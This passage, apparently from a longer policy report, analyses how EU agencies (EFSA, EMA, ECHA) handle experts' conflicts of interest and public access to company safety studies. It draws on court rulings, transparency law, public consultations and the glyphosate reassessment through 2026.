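EFSA attributed the fall in screening to the pandemic, when it gave this work lower priority, and to faults in a new computer system. More than half of the conflicts were in animal health and pesticides. EFSA granted a waiver in 58 of the 94 cases, so most of the experts with a conflict still took part, though not in a leading role.

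A rate of 0.7 per cent does show that few of the people who reach the screening declare a forbidden tie. That may be because the rules work as a deterrent, since a scientist who knows that a consultancy means exclusion either gives it up or doesn't apply. It says little about ties that the rules allow, which explain much of the distance between EFSA's rate and the Observatory's 46 per cent. (The units differ as well, because one expert can file several declarations.)

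The rate would also be just as low if every expert with a forbidden tie had left it out of their declaration. EFSA is supposed to check a random sample of declarations twice a year, but it made no checks in 2020 and only one round in 2021. The checks compared each declaration with documents such as the expert's CV and used no outside sources, and Economisti Associati questioned whether they could detect an undisclosed interest. The checks found six serious omissions in five years. Comparing the declarations with an independent record, such as the public database of company payments that France keeps for health products, would be a much better test.

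EFSA has also made mistakes. In 2018 it failed to exclude an expert from a meeting even though the expert's declaration showed a conflict of interest. Its lawyers found no sign that the expert had unduly influenced the draft, and EFSA pointed out that a full panel had reviewed the text afterwards.

### Aplidin and Hopveus

The most important rulings on conflicts of interest concern EMA, and they came from companies whose medicines the Commission had refused.

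Pharma Mar, a Spanish company, wanted to sell Aplidin for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The Commission refused authorisation in 2018 after a negative opinion from CHMP, EMA's medicines committee. The company objected that an expert CHMP had consulted worked for a university hospital involved in developing rival treatments. In October 2020 the General Court annulled the refusal (T-594/18), reasoning that the hospital counted as a pharmaceutical company under EMA's policy.

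Germany and Estonia appealed, and in June 2023 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside. It rejected the view that a whole university hospital counts as a pharmaceutical company because one part of it develops medicines. The General Court's reading would have ruled out many hospital doctors, who treat the diseases in question.

The second case concerned Hopveus, a sodium oxybate medicine for alcohol dependence. CHMP gave a negative opinion, the French company D & A Pharma asked for a re-examination, and CHMP consulted an ad hoc group of experts. The group included people who had worked as investigators or advisers for makers of rival products. CHMP's second opinion was also negative, and in July 2020 the Commission refused to authorise the medicine.

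The General Court dismissed the company's action because EMA's policy allowed these experts to take part. EMA and the Commission argued that the policy struck a detailed balance between impartiality and expertise, and that the legislators had left that balance to EMA. FRA's *CJEU Case C-291/22 P / Judgment* (2024), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, reproduces passages in which the Court of Justice accepted that EMA has broad discretion but held that EMA must use it in keeping with the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter gives everyone the right to have their affairs handled impartially. The Court found that one member of the group had a conflict, and annulled the refusal in March 2024.

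In EU law, impartiality has a subjective side, which concerns what a particular official thinks, and an objective side, which concerns whether the institution offers enough guarantees to remove legitimate doubt. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties steps down without anyone having to prove that the shares would affect the verdict. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same logic to EMA's experts. Its press release *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024) states that the agency cannot avoid its duty "by requiring the applicant to prove the bias of the committee member".

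That seems right, if only because nobody outside the room could prove bias. CHMP deliberates in private, and a biased remark and an honest one can be identical. The drawback is that a refused company can search the experts' declarations for a tie to a competitor and win without showing that the opinion was wrong. The litigation is also one-sided, because a company sues when a conflicted expert may have helped to block its product, but when the expert may have helped to get it approved, usually nobody has both the standing and the money to go to court.

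The Court also objected that EMA had convened the ad hoc group instead of its standing advisory group on psychiatry. If a company asks for a standing group in good time and gives reasons, CHMP must consult one. The ruling did not establish that Hopveus works. It also led the Commission to withdraw its refusal of Aplidin a few months later, and that application went back to EMA.

### The lecanemab meeting and EMA's new policy

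The judgment disrupted an EMA drug review within days. On 11 March 2024, three days before the ruling, EMA's neurology advisory group had met to discuss lecanemab, the Alzheimer's drug on which CHMP later split almost evenly. Eisai was due to explain its case to CHMP on 19 March. Alzheimer Europe's *Lecanemab deliberations regarding the Marketing Authorisation Application in the EU* (2024) reported that EMA cancelled that hearing and annulled the group's advice. EMA then had to convene the group again. Eisai said the reasons were procedural and unrelated to the drug. The trade publication Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024) called the ruling's impact unprecedented.

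EMA then revised its rules, and the new *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024) has been in force since 1 May 2025. Current employees, general advisers and shareholders of pharmaceutical companies cannot do any work for the agency. For other interests, restrictions depend on the type of interest, how recent it is and the task, and they are stricter for chairs and rapporteurs than for ordinary members. For three years after leaving a company, an expert cannot take part in decisions on any of its medicines.

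The revision settles the question raised in Aplidin by assessing units within a university or hospital separately. A unit that makes medicines or applies to sell them can count as a company, but the rest of the institution does not. Experts are still barred from handling applications from their own institution.

A doctor who is currently running a company's trial may not discuss or vote on that medicine or any other medicine for the same condition. This rule would have kept a rival's current investigator out of the Hopveus group. Once the trial ends, however, the restriction covers only the medicine the doctor tested, and a doctor who is an ordinary member may judge its competitors the next day. A company that lost its case after such a vote could argue, on the Court's reasoning, that a legitimate doubt about the doctor's impartiality does not disappear when the trial ends.

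If EMA needs someone whose interests rule out membership, it can invite that person as an expert witness. The witness gives evidence either in writing or in the part of the meeting where the company is present and can ask questions. The witness is absent when the committee deliberates.

### ECHA's rules beside the other two

ECHA leaves more to the judgement of its committee chairs. Each chair screens the declarations with help from ECHA's staff and sorts the interests into three levels. The chair decides how far a member with a middle-level interest may take part, but that member can't vote or pass the vote to someone else. The table is based on ECHA's 2022 procedure, as Vos and colleagues describe it, and on the 2025 rules of EFSA and EMA.

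| | EFSA | ECHA | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years the declaration covers | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Who screens | Scientific unit, then legal staff | Chair of each committee | EMA's staff, after an automatic first sorting |
| Private research funding | Above 25% of funding in the group's field: no membership, and a two-year wait | Above 25% of the research budget from one company: no part in decisions on that company, and a five-year wait | No percentage; current company funding bars the expert from being rapporteur on that company's medicines |
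| Way in for people with a conflict | Waiver, or hearing expert | Partial participation without a vote | Expert witness |

ECHA looks back furthest at experts' research funding but applies the mildest restriction, because the expert stays on the committee and steps aside only from matters involving the company concerned. It is stricter than EFSA about academics' outside work. A university employee on RAC, its risk committee, may not do any consultancy for the chemical industry. Vos and colleagues could see no clear rationale for the differences between the agencies and recommended harmonising them. Some of the variation does have a reason, because CHMP decides on one company's product at a time and can identify exactly whose funding is relevant, while an EFSA panel that writes a general opinion on an additive affects every company that uses it.

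### One academic under two sets of rules

Suppose a gastroenterologist at a public university, Professor Lind, leads a trial of a gut-bacteria capsule for irritable bowel syndrome. The manufacturer pays for the trial. It hopes to sell the capsule as a medicine and already sells a similar product as a food supplement, so EMA and EFSA might both want her advice.

Suppose a scientist wants to join an EFSA panel on gut health. EFSA would first look at her research funding. Say she had €1 million over the past two years, including €200,000 for work on gut health, and a company supplied €60,000 of that €200,000.

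60,000 ÷ 200,000 = 30 per cent

She is above the limit and cannot join the panel. If she then won a public grant of €50,000 for gut research, private money would fall to 60,000 ÷ 250,000 = 24 per cent of her funding and she could join, although the company would still be paying her the same amount. Below the limit, she would have to leave the room when the panel discussed her trial, but the funding would not stop her from assessing the company's other products. If she had given the company one afternoon of unpaid advice on gut health, however, she would be barred for two years.

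EMA would ignore the amounts and look at her role as the trial's investigator.

| Professor Lind's situation | EFSA panel on gut health | Member of CHMP |
|---|---|---|
| Trial running, 30% private money | Cannot join | Can join, but sits out every medicine for irritable bowel syndrome |
| Trial running, 24% private money | Can join, but leaves when the panel discusses her trial | The same |
| Trial and funding ended a year ago, 30% private money | Cannot join | Sits out only the capsule and can vote on its rivals |
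| Trial and funding ended four years ago | Can join | No restriction |

EMA's approach makes more sense for a single trial, because a sponsor's influence over an investigator does not weaken when she wins a public grant. EFSA's percentage rule is better at identifying a scientist whose whole laboratory depends on industry. If Professor Lind ran trials for five companies on five diseases, EMA would exclude her from those five topics and treat her as independent on the rest.

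### Do strict rules keep out the best experts?

EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry federation, responded to EMA's new policy by warning that strict readings of "conflict of interest" could worsen "significant workforce challenges", particularly as research becomes more specialised (Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*). The argument is strongest for rare diseases, where the few doctors who have seen many patients have probably all worked on the one company-funded trial. It is no less valid because it comes from the industry that funds the trials, though that industry would benefit if EMA accepted it.

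EFSA's experience offers some support. In interviews and a survey, Economisti Associati found that the waiting periods had reduced the pool of eligible experts, especially in fields where companies pay for most of the research. It cited a growing use of hearing experts as evidence. But the number in the table above grew little, staying between 308 and 319 except for a peak in 2020. It may have grown before 2018, or EFSA may have managed with fewer specialists. An earlier review for EFSA, from 2021, found that the quality of its work had not suffered and that its rules were probably among the strictest of any EU agency.

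Prescrire, a French medical journal funded by subscriptions and without advertising, has long argued that agencies can find independent experts if they look for them and value their work, and that a committee can question specialists with company ties without letting them deliberate. Most CHMP decisions also do not require anyone who has worked on the product. The lecanemab vote, for example, depended on a value judgement, which a clinician or statistician with no connection to the company can make as well as the trial's investigators.

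Prescrire's answer works less well for mistakes that nobody thinks to ask about. A hearing expert answers questions, and RAC never asked the right one about the density of titanium dioxide. Someone who handled such powders every day might have raised the problem unasked, but many of those people work in or with the industry. An agency could recover part of that knowledge by sending outside specialists a draft of the committee's reasoning and asking them in writing to look for errors. The specialists would stay out of the vote but could comment on more than the committee had thought to ask, and the exchange would leave a record that a court could examine.

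On balance, the claim justifies a narrow exception for fields with very few specialists, which EFSA's waivers roughly provide, but not looser rules in general. Alcohol dependence, for instance, is common, so EMA could probably have found enough specialists without ties to a competitor.

### Interests that the forms barely reach

The declarations mainly cover money and give much less attention to national loyalty. EFSA's rules do not treat work for a national institute as a conflict of interest unless the expert also takes part in decisions, and the law forbids governments to instruct their scientists. Economisti Associati recommended that EFSA explicitly name national interests and political pressure, but conceded that it is hard to write questions about them for a form. The 2024 policy's definition of a conflict still does not include them.

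Scientists also have career interests. A toxicologist who has spent 20 years showing that a substance is dangerous, or that it is safe, has a reputation at stake in the next assessment. EFSA's ban on reviewing one's own work covers the toxicologist's papers but not the theory behind them. The ban also exempts opinions that EFSA's own groups adopted, so the people who approved an opinion may later judge a challenge to it. The panel chairs did this after the dissent on antibiotic resistance genes.

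The form has no specific heading for positions taken in public. A campaign group's employee cannot join an EFSA panel, but if a professor had signed an open letter about glyphosate, EFSA would have to treat the signature as an "other relevant interest" and decide case by case.

Agencies have good reason to treat money more strictly than convictions. Company money is easy to record, an expert can refuse it, and any bias it creates nearly always favours the company's product. Experts' convictions differ, so they may partly balance out on a panel of 15 or 20 people. A rule against prior opinions would also exclude anyone who had studied the question long enough to form one.

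The balancing fails when one person or one country writes the draft that everybody else starts from. In that case, dividing the work probably helps more than requiring further disclosure on a declaration form. CHMP does this by appointing a second rapporteur, and the Commission did it when it gave the latest glyphosate assessment to four member states, after Germany had written the previous one alone.

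## Access to company studies and public consultation

The four countries that jointly drafted the latest glyphosate assessment still worked from a dossier compiled by the manufacturers. During the earlier assessment, outsiders could not read most of the company studies. Much of the public distrust of EFSA's 2015 conclusion came from this lack of access, and in 2019 the EU changed the law.

### Why the company pays for the studies

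Morvillo (2020) points out in *Glyphosate Effect* that applicants own most of the data because they must prove that their substances are safe. They commission the studies from private laboratories, which follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of international rules for recording and storing results. American regulators introduced the first version of these rules in the 1970s, after they discovered that a large contract laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, had falsified safety tests.

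The company, rather than taxpayers, should pay for the tests because it expects to profit from the product. Requiring the tests also keeps the product off the market until they are done. Morvillo notes the paradox that this precautionary rule became a main source of doubt about the assessments.

The applicant must also search the scientific literature from the previous ten years and report which studies are relevant and reliable. The dossier therefore contains the company's assessment of independent research, including research by its critics.

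Until 2021, little prevented an applicant from leaving out an unfavourable study, because it did not have to tell anyone that the study existed. Suppose a substance causes tumours and each study has a 50 per cent chance of detecting them. A company that commissioned five studies would have a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of at least one clean result, and could submit only that study.

### What outsiders could not check

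In 2015, EFSA and IARC reached opposite conclusions about whether glyphosate causes cancer. *EFSA and EU member states vs. WHO on glyphosate as carcinogen*, a Corporate Europe Observatory article in The Ecologist, reports that IARC's toxicologist Kathryn Guyton could not explain the difference because she had not been able to read the company studies that EFSA considered pivotal. EFSA declined to publish the raw data, arguing that it had already released about as much detail as a journal article contains. Companies objected that the study reports held trade secrets and that competitors could use them to win authorisations elsewhere.

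The objection about competitors is reasonable, since a long-term animal study is expensive and a regulator in another country might accept a copy. But it is only a reason to stop people from reusing the studies, and the public could read them under such a ban.

In December 2016 EFSA gave a group of members of the European Parliament raw data from the key glyphosate studies. Portier analysed them and wrote to the Commission's president in May 2017 that the agencies had overlooked eight significant increases in tumours. EFSA and ECHA did not change their conclusions, but both sides could now see the data they were arguing about.

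### The Monsanto papers and the review of 2000

In March 2017 an American court began releasing internal Monsanto documents that lawyers had obtained for cancer patients suing the company. These "Monsanto papers" suggested that the company had influenced research that regulators and scientists treated as independent.

The best-known document is a February 2015 email by William Heydens, a Monsanto toxicologist, about a planned paper to counter IARC. He proposed that Monsanto could write parts of it and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled a 2000 review by Williams, Kroes and Munro in the same way. That review, among the most cited papers on the subject, had concluded that glyphosate posed no health risk to people. Monsanto denied ghostwriting and pointed out that the review's acknowledgements named Monsanto staff.

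Other documents concerned James Parry, a British specialist in genetic damage whom Monsanto had consulted in 1999. Parry recommended further tests, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said the company never gave his report to regulators. No European rule at the time would have led to the report's disclosure.

EFSA examined whether the papers affected its conclusion. It replied in 2017 that the 2000 review was one of two disputed articles among about 700 references on toxicity to mammals, and that its experts had relied on the original studies, not on the reviews. This is a strong answer on the cancer finding, but it also meant that the public had to trust EFSA's reading of studies they could not obtain.

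The journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, retracted the review at the end of 2025, more than eight years after the email became public. Its co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, wrote that the conclusions on cancer rested solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other studies existed, and that Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write the text without being listed as authors. The historian Naomi Oreskes and her colleague Alexander Kaurov had asked for the retraction after showing how widely the paper was still cited. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintained that the acknowledgements had been adequate.

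### The copied passages in the German draft

A second dispute arose in 2017, when newspapers reported that BfR's draft assessment of glyphosate repeated passages from the manufacturers' application. Members of the European Parliament then commissioned an analysis by Stefan Weber, an Austrian plagiarism expert, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at Global 2000. Their analysis, published in January 2019, classed about half of the text in the chapters on published health studies as plagiarism. They also said that BfR had copied the manufacturers' description of how they evaluated the literature and presented it as its own method.

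BfR replied that assessors may adopt an applicant's text once they have checked it and agree with it. The Ecologist had already reported in 2015 that, because of the huge number of studies, BfR used the producers' summaries and added comments where it saw a need.

Copying a description of how many mice a laboratory used does no harm. Copying the passages on published research was more serious because they included the company's reasons for discounting studies that suggested a danger. A reader could not tell which judgements BfR had formed itself and which it had accepted from the company. BfR could easily have marked the copied text with quotation marks. The copying does not prove that the judgements were wrong, and the four countries that later drafted the new assessment also found no case for a cancer classification.

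### Two court rulings on access

On 7 March 2019 the General Court decided two cases about access to the glyphosate studies. In *Tweedale v EFSA* (T-716/14), a researcher had asked for two studies that EFSA had used to set the acceptable daily intake. In *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (T-329/17), four Green members of the European Parliament had asked for the methods and results of unpublished cancer studies. EFSA had refused, mainly to protect the companies' commercial interests.

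Under an EU regulation that implements the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information, the public interest in disclosure automatically outweighs commercial interests if the information relates to emissions into the environment. EFSA argued that laboratory studies of toxicity are not information about emissions. The court rejected this argument and annulled both refusals. It reasoned that normal use of glyphosate releases it into the environment, so its emissions are not hypothetical, and that the public needs to know how those emissions may affect people. The studies therefore related to emissions even though they took place in a laboratory.

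Under the rulings, EFSA cannot weigh a company's interest against the public's once a study counts as information on emissions. But the rulings apply only when somebody asks for a particular document. Anthony Tweedale had waited nearly five years, while few comment periods last more than two months.

### From a citizens' initiative to a new law

A European Citizens' Initiative lets a million people from at least seven member states ask the Commission to propose a law. More than a million signed one against glyphosate in 2017. They asked for a ban on the herbicide, binding targets for reducing pesticide use, and assessments based only on published studies that public authorities had commissioned.

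The Commission answered on 12 December 2017, the day it renewed glyphosate's approval. It rejected the ban and the targets, and refused to move the cost of testing from companies to taxpayers. But it promised a law to make the studies more transparent, and proposed one in April 2018.

Parliament had meanwhile set up a special committee on pesticide authorisation, whose report it adopted in January 2019. According to Morvillo, Parliament and the Commission's scientific advisers wanted a register of all commissioned studies and closer scrutiny of laboratories. Parliament also complained that applicants for a first approval can choose which country drafts the assessment. Only 11 of the 28 member states had been chosen, and four of them handled 80 per cent of the applications.

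### Regulation 2019/1381 step by step

The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), has applied since 27 March 2021. It covers all products that EFSA must assess before companies can sell them, such as food additives, genetically modified crops and pesticides. Companies still choose, commission and pay for the studies.

A company may ask EFSA's staff what an application must contain. The advice does not bind the scientists who later assess the application, and the staff who gave it may not help prepare that assessment. EFSA publishes a summary of the advice.

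Before a study begins, the company must notify EFSA of the study's title, scope, laboratory and planned dates. EU laboratories must report the same studies, so EFSA can compare the two lists. If an application includes a study that was never reported to EFSA, or omits one that was, the company must give a valid reason. Otherwise EFSA rejects the application, and after the company resubmits it in full, EFSA waits six months before looking at it again.

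**Consultation on planned studies.** A company that seeks to renew an approval must announce the studies it plans to do. EFSA consults the public on them and then advises the company. This lets outsiders object to a poor design before anyone spends money or uses animals on it.

Once an application is valid, EFSA publishes the studies and data on its website. The company may ask to keep certain details confidential, such as the manufacturing process, and EFSA has ten weeks to decide. Publication does not license others to use the data in their own applications, which addresses companies' concern about competitors.

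**Consultation on the dossier.** EFSA asks whether anyone knows of other relevant data or studies.

When there is serious controversy or results conflict, the Commission may ask EFSA to commission verification studies, which check the evidence at public expense. Morvillo thinks these studies could connect the scientific debate with the wider public one, but the Commission alone decides whether to request them. It does not seem to have done so for glyphosate.

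Notification works well against a company that runs five studies and submits only one. It does less to prevent poor study design, because a company can still notify, publish and submit a single study that is too small to detect an effect. The duty also excludes studies commissioned before March 2021. When a laboratory is outside the EU, EFSA may have no second list of studies to compare with the company's.

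### How the rules have worked

Vos and colleagues judged EFSA's transparency favourably in 2023 and called it the only agency that systematically publishes the studies behind applications. But they criticised gaps in its yearly reporting on requests for documents.

They also describe EFSA's test for confidentiality claims. EFSA presumes that disclosure does no significant harm if the possible loss is below 5 per cent of the company's yearly turnover, or if the document is more than five years old. The loss threshold is €500 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €100,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million. The test is therefore much harder for large pesticide makers to meet than for small firms.

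Morvillo doubted that the law would change who controls the information, because the applicant still marks what it wants kept confidential. The 2019 rulings had set a higher standard, at least for substances that people release into the environment. Anyone who requests a document that EFSA has withheld can still rely on those rulings.

The new law did not cover the glyphosate renewal that ended in 2023, because the manufacturers had applied before it took effect. They published their dossier on their own website instead.

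### Changes proposed and adopted in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), proposed in December, would amend these rules, mainly to bring products to market sooner. EFSA would advise companies on the design of their studies as well as on the contents of an application. The wait after a notification failure would fall from six months to three. The proposal would remove the requirement to consult on planned renewal studies but keep the consultation on the finished dossier.

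AseBio (2026), the Spanish biotechnology trade association, welcomed the changes because companies are unsure which data EFSA wants and face high costs when they have to resubmit. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) also acknowledged that early guidance could improve applications. Good advice on study design could reduce animal testing and prevent data gaps like those that left EFSA unable to assess neonicotinoids fully.

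However, the proposed wording omits the rule that keeps staff who advise a company out of the later assessment. It would also make EFSA employees the non-voting chairs of the scientific panels, so an employee could help a company design a study and later lead the discussion of its results. The proposal repeats that advice does not bind the panels, but restoring the omitted rule would be a better safeguard.

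A companion text, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would remove the expiry date from most pesticide approvals. The Commission argues that routine renewals take up staff whom national authorities need for work on new and safer substances. It could still order a full renewal or a targeted reassessment of a particular substance, but the public would lose the fixed dates at which companies must now update their evidence and outsiders can comment on it. In June 2026 foodwatch (2026), a consumer campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission had prepared this package without an impact assessment or a meaningful public consultation.

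Chemicals law is moving closer to EFSA's model. A regulation adopted in November 2025 requires companies to give advance notice of studies and lets ECHA commission its own, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, reports that the duty to notify applies from 2 November 2027.

### Medicines: clinical reports and public hearings

EMA has released clinical trial reports on request since 2010. In October 2016 it began to publish them without waiting for requests, with patients' identities and some commercial details removed. It suspended publication in 2018 as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam, but later made an exception for Covid-19 medicines. It resumed in 2023, starting with medicines that contain a new active substance.

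EMA publishes company study reports after the Commission has decided on the medicine. Independent researchers can then find errors that matter for doctors and later reviews, but too late to influence EMA's opinion. EFSA publishes company studies while its assessment is still open.

| | EFSA | ECHA | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of studies before they start | Since March 2021 | From November 2027 | Public register of clinical trials |
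| Publication of company studies | When the application is valid | Not systematic | Clinical reports, after the decision |
| Public comment | On the dossier, and on many draft opinions | On proposals to classify a substance | None on a new medicine; hearings in some safety reviews |

EMA's safety committee can also hold public hearings when it reviews a medicine already on sale. It held the first in September 2017, on valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Valproate can cause malformations and developmental disorders in children whose mothers take it while pregnant. The committee asked for people's views on the risks, the existing precautions, and what else should be done.

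Patients and mothers of affected children testified that many women had never received the warnings EMA agreed in 2014. Early in the year after the hearing, the committee recommended banning valproate in pregnancy, with an exception for some women with epilepsy, and requiring a pregnancy prevention programme and a warning on the box. Doctors already knew that valproate could cause malformations, but the testimony showed that the precautions were failing in practice, which the company's trials could not have revealed.

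### What a consultation asks for

EFSA's first consultation on the renewal of glyphosate ran from 12 March to 11 May 2014, although the law did not require one. GM-Free Cymru, a Welsh group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, wanted to take part and complained that the procedure was "byzantine" and "kafkaesque".

According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 952/2014/OV* (November 2015), participants in EFSA's public consultation had to fill in an online form to receive the draft and accept a disclaimer that EFSA could disregard comments unrelated to risk assessment. They then entered each comment in a template with five sections of four-column tables, matching the parts of the report. The draft and its annexes came to 3,945 pages, so reading all of it in the full 60 days would have meant about 66 pages a day. EFSA received 28 contributions.

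EFSA defended the template as the only practical way to sort comments on such a long document, and argued that it encouraged people to read the text. It added that "unqualified and unscientific concerns" had no place in its work. After the complaint, it dropped the disclaimer and simplified the instructions. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found no maladministration, partly because EFSA had accepted two contributions in other formats, including the complainant's. She thought the template was justified but warned that making it mandatory in every case could keep citizens from taking part.

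EFSA and ECHA consulted in parallel on the next draft from 23 September to 22 November 2021 and received 416 submissions. If that draft was about as long as the 11,000-page final version, a reader would have needed to get through about 180 pages a day to finish it before the consultation closed. Publishing the evidence allows people to check it, but mainly those with enough time and access to a toxicologist.

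The comments then go to the countries that wrote the draft. The manufacturers respond to them, the drafting countries state whether they agree, and the national experts discuss any remaining points. EFSA published all the comments and a record of how the experts had dealt with them. Commenters could look up the answers, but the procedure had no second round in which they could reply to the manufacturers.

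### When comments made a difference

The four countries revised their draft report in response to the 2021 comments and further data from the manufacturers. The comments also led the agencies to postpone the end of the assessment. The conclusion on cancer did not change.

A draft opinion on bisphenol A changed more. In December 2021 EFSA proposed a tolerable daily intake of 0.04 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, 100,000 times lower than the old limit. After a consultation in which EMA and others criticised the calculation, EFSA settled on 0.2 nanograms, five times the draft figure. The critics had challenged particular steps in the reasoning, which the panel could redo, but they did not persuade EFSA on their main objection, about what counts as a harm.

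In 2017, a year after ECHA's consultation on glyphosate had closed, a British citizen sent the agency studies that he thought its opinion should have considered. ECHA replied even though they were late. The European Ombudsman, O'Reilly, accepted in a January 2018 decision, *Päätös asiassa 1769/2017/JAS* (Finnish for "Decision in case 1769/2017/JAS"), that an agency need not reopen its work for late comments if it has held a proper consultation.

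ECHA's explanation in that case was less convincing. It wrote that its risk committee can consider only studies that follow internationally agreed methods, such as the OECD's test guidelines. Read literally, this would exclude the studies of farmers' health that the committee did discuss. It would also leave the public with little to contribute, because few besides manufacturers can pay for a study that meets those guidelines.

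### Evidence and preferences

People send two kinds of comment to a consultation. A scientist may write that the draft overlooks a study or applies the wrong statistical test, which is evidence an assessor can use no matter how many people send it. Another person may write that no risk from a weedkiller is worth taking when farmers could weed by machine. That is a preference about what society should accept, so it is a matter for the Commission and national governments, even if it was sent to the agency.

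Critics object that the agencies invite both opinions and evidence but use only the evidence. A notice of a "public consultation" on glyphosate suggests that the public's opinion of glyphosate will count. Someone who responds with an opinion may take the time to fill in the template and then find the comment marked as outside the scope.

EFSA is right not to count preferences, because if letters opposing a substance could lead it to judge the substance more carcinogenic, letters from farmers could have the opposite effect. But the decision-makers have no equally orderly process for receiving preferences. The national representatives who vote on pesticides meet in private, and Morvillo criticises the 2019 reform for improving only the scientific stage and leaving the political stage unchanged. The citizens' initiative did reach the Commission, and its more than one million signatures helped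 produce a transparency law, although transparency was probably not the main demand of most signatories.

Some comments fit neither description. A beekeeper who writes that losing 7 per cent of a colony is too much is criticising a limit in a scientific guidance document, but that limit depends on a choice about how much harm to tolerate. For honeybees, EFSA eventually passed that choice to the agriculture ministers. An agency could do the same in other consultations by publishing the comments about acceptable harm separately and asking the Commission to answer them when it presents its draft decision. The invitation to comment should also state which questions the agency can answer.

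## Reopening a settled opinion: glyphosate from 2019 to 2026

Comments that reach an agency after it has adopted an opinion seldom change anything, and those the British citizen sent to ECHA in 2017 did not. Pesticide law allows the question to be reopened when the approval expires, when the Commission requests it after new evidence appears, or when a court rules against a decision on the substance. All three happened with glyphosate between 2019 and 2026.

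When a substance's approval nears expiry, its manufacturers must show again that it is safe. The Commission can order a reassessment at any time, but it then needs solid evidence to restrict the substance, as the neonicotinoid judgments established. Environmental groups can ask the Commission to review its decision and can sue if it declines. If a court agrees with them, it sends the matter back to the Commission rather than reassessing the science itself.

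Of the three, only expiry works without anyone raising an alarm, and the Commission's proposal to remove most expiry dates would weaken it. Moreau (2026), in *La parole des scientifiques est bafouée*, reported that on 30 September 2026 the member states agreed on a reform that would extend many approvals by several years. Several campaign groups denounced the reform.

### Four rapporteurs instead of one

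In the second review, four member states shared the drafting that Germany had done alone in the first. The table gives the length of each step, rounded to whole months, based on the dates in EFSA's account of the case.

| Step | Completed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers apply | December 2019 | |
| Manufacturers submit the full dossier | June 2020 | 6 |
| Four states deliver their first draft | June 2021 | 12 |
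| Public consultations close | November 2021 | 5 |
| RAC adopts its hazard opinion | May 2022 | 6 |
| Four states deliver the revised draft | September 2022 | 4 |
| EFSA sends its conclusion to the Commission | July 2023 | 9 |
| Commission renews the approval | November 2023 | 5 |

The review took nearly four years, but the law lets manufacturers apply for renewal as late as three years before an approval expires, so the EU extended the old approval by one year.

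One of the four was Sweden, whose expert had dissented in 2015. This time Sweden agreed that glyphosate needed no cancer classification, which is modest evidence that the earlier result did not depend on Germany's drafting. However, the four, like Germany, worked from the manufacturers' dossier.

Campaign groups had a better hearing before RAC than in 2015. GMWatch's *Health and environmental groups raise alarm* reports that the Health and Environment Alliance (HEAL), the European Environmental Bureau and ClientEarth brought in their own experts, including the cancer researcher Siegfried Knasmüller of the Medical University of Vienna, the toxicologist Peter Clausing, and Portier. They failed to persuade the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Glyphosate ECHA classification* (2022) reports that Clausing accused ECHA of repeating its "scientific misconduct from 2017".

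HEAL also published a report, co-written by Clausing, arguing that the agencies had wrongly dismissed the tumours in laboratory animals. ECHA (2022) replied that RAC had considered everything in the four states' dossier and all the consultation comments. Clausing and PAN Europe added that the assessors had not properly considered oxidative stress, for which IARC had found strong evidence (PAN Europe's *EU glyphosate evaluation fails to acknowledge key mechanism*).

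One detail of the timetable gave the critics some reason for suspicion. ECHA held a further consultation from 29 March to 14 April 2022 on documents that might bear on glyphosate's classification, including for cancer. RAC's rapporteurs submitted their draft opinion on 30 March, the day after the consultation opened. They could still revise the draft before RAC adopted it two months later, but anyone who commented in April did so after it had been submitted.

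### Data gaps and the ten-year renewal

In July 2023 EFSA reported that it had found no "critical areas of concern" for glyphosate. EFSA calls a concern critical only when it affects every proposed use of a substance and so prevents approval. EFSA had identified a high long-term risk to wild mammals for 12 of the 23 proposed uses, but this did not count as critical because it did not affect all of them.

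EFSA also listed data gaps. It could not finish assessing one impurity in glyphosate, consumers' dietary exposure or the risk to aquatic plants. It could draw no firm conclusion on biodiversity, partly because the risk managers had never agreed on what to protect, a problem that had also delayed the assessments of bees.

PAN Europe's *No Qualified Majority for glyphosate renewal* argued that these gaps should have ruled out a renewal. The critics have a stronger case here than on cancer. In 2013 the Commission restricted neonicotinoid products partly because of gaps in the data, even though the Commission bore the burden of proof. In a renewal the manufacturers bear that burden, so a gap should count against them more. The Commission could answer that EFSA had found high acute risks from neonicotinoids on major crops but expected no harm to consumers in the areas where glyphosate data were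 missing, though this doesn't address the gap on aquatic plants.

The governments' votes left the decision to the Commission, which renewed the approval for ten years, twice the period granted in 2017, and banned the use of glyphosate to dry out crops just before harvest. By then the Ramazzini Institute, a cancer research centre in Bologna, had reported early signs of leukaemia in rats. PAN Europe accused the authorities of ignoring these warnings. The agencies could hardly have assessed results that the institute had not yet published, but the Commission could have renewed the approval for a shorter period while it waited for them.

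### The Ramazzini rats

Panzacchi and colleagues at the institute published the results in *Environmental Health* in June 2025. They tested pure glyphosate and two commercial weedkillers, Roundup Bioflow and RangerPro, so their work covered both the substance EFSA assesses and the products IARC also considers.

They put each of the three in the drinking water of pregnant rats from the sixth day of pregnancy, then gave it to the offspring for up to 104 weeks. The doses were 0.5, 5 and 50 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day. The lowest equals the EU's acceptable daily intake for people. Three substances at three doses, plus one control group, made ten groups of 51 males and 51 females, or 1,020 rats in all.

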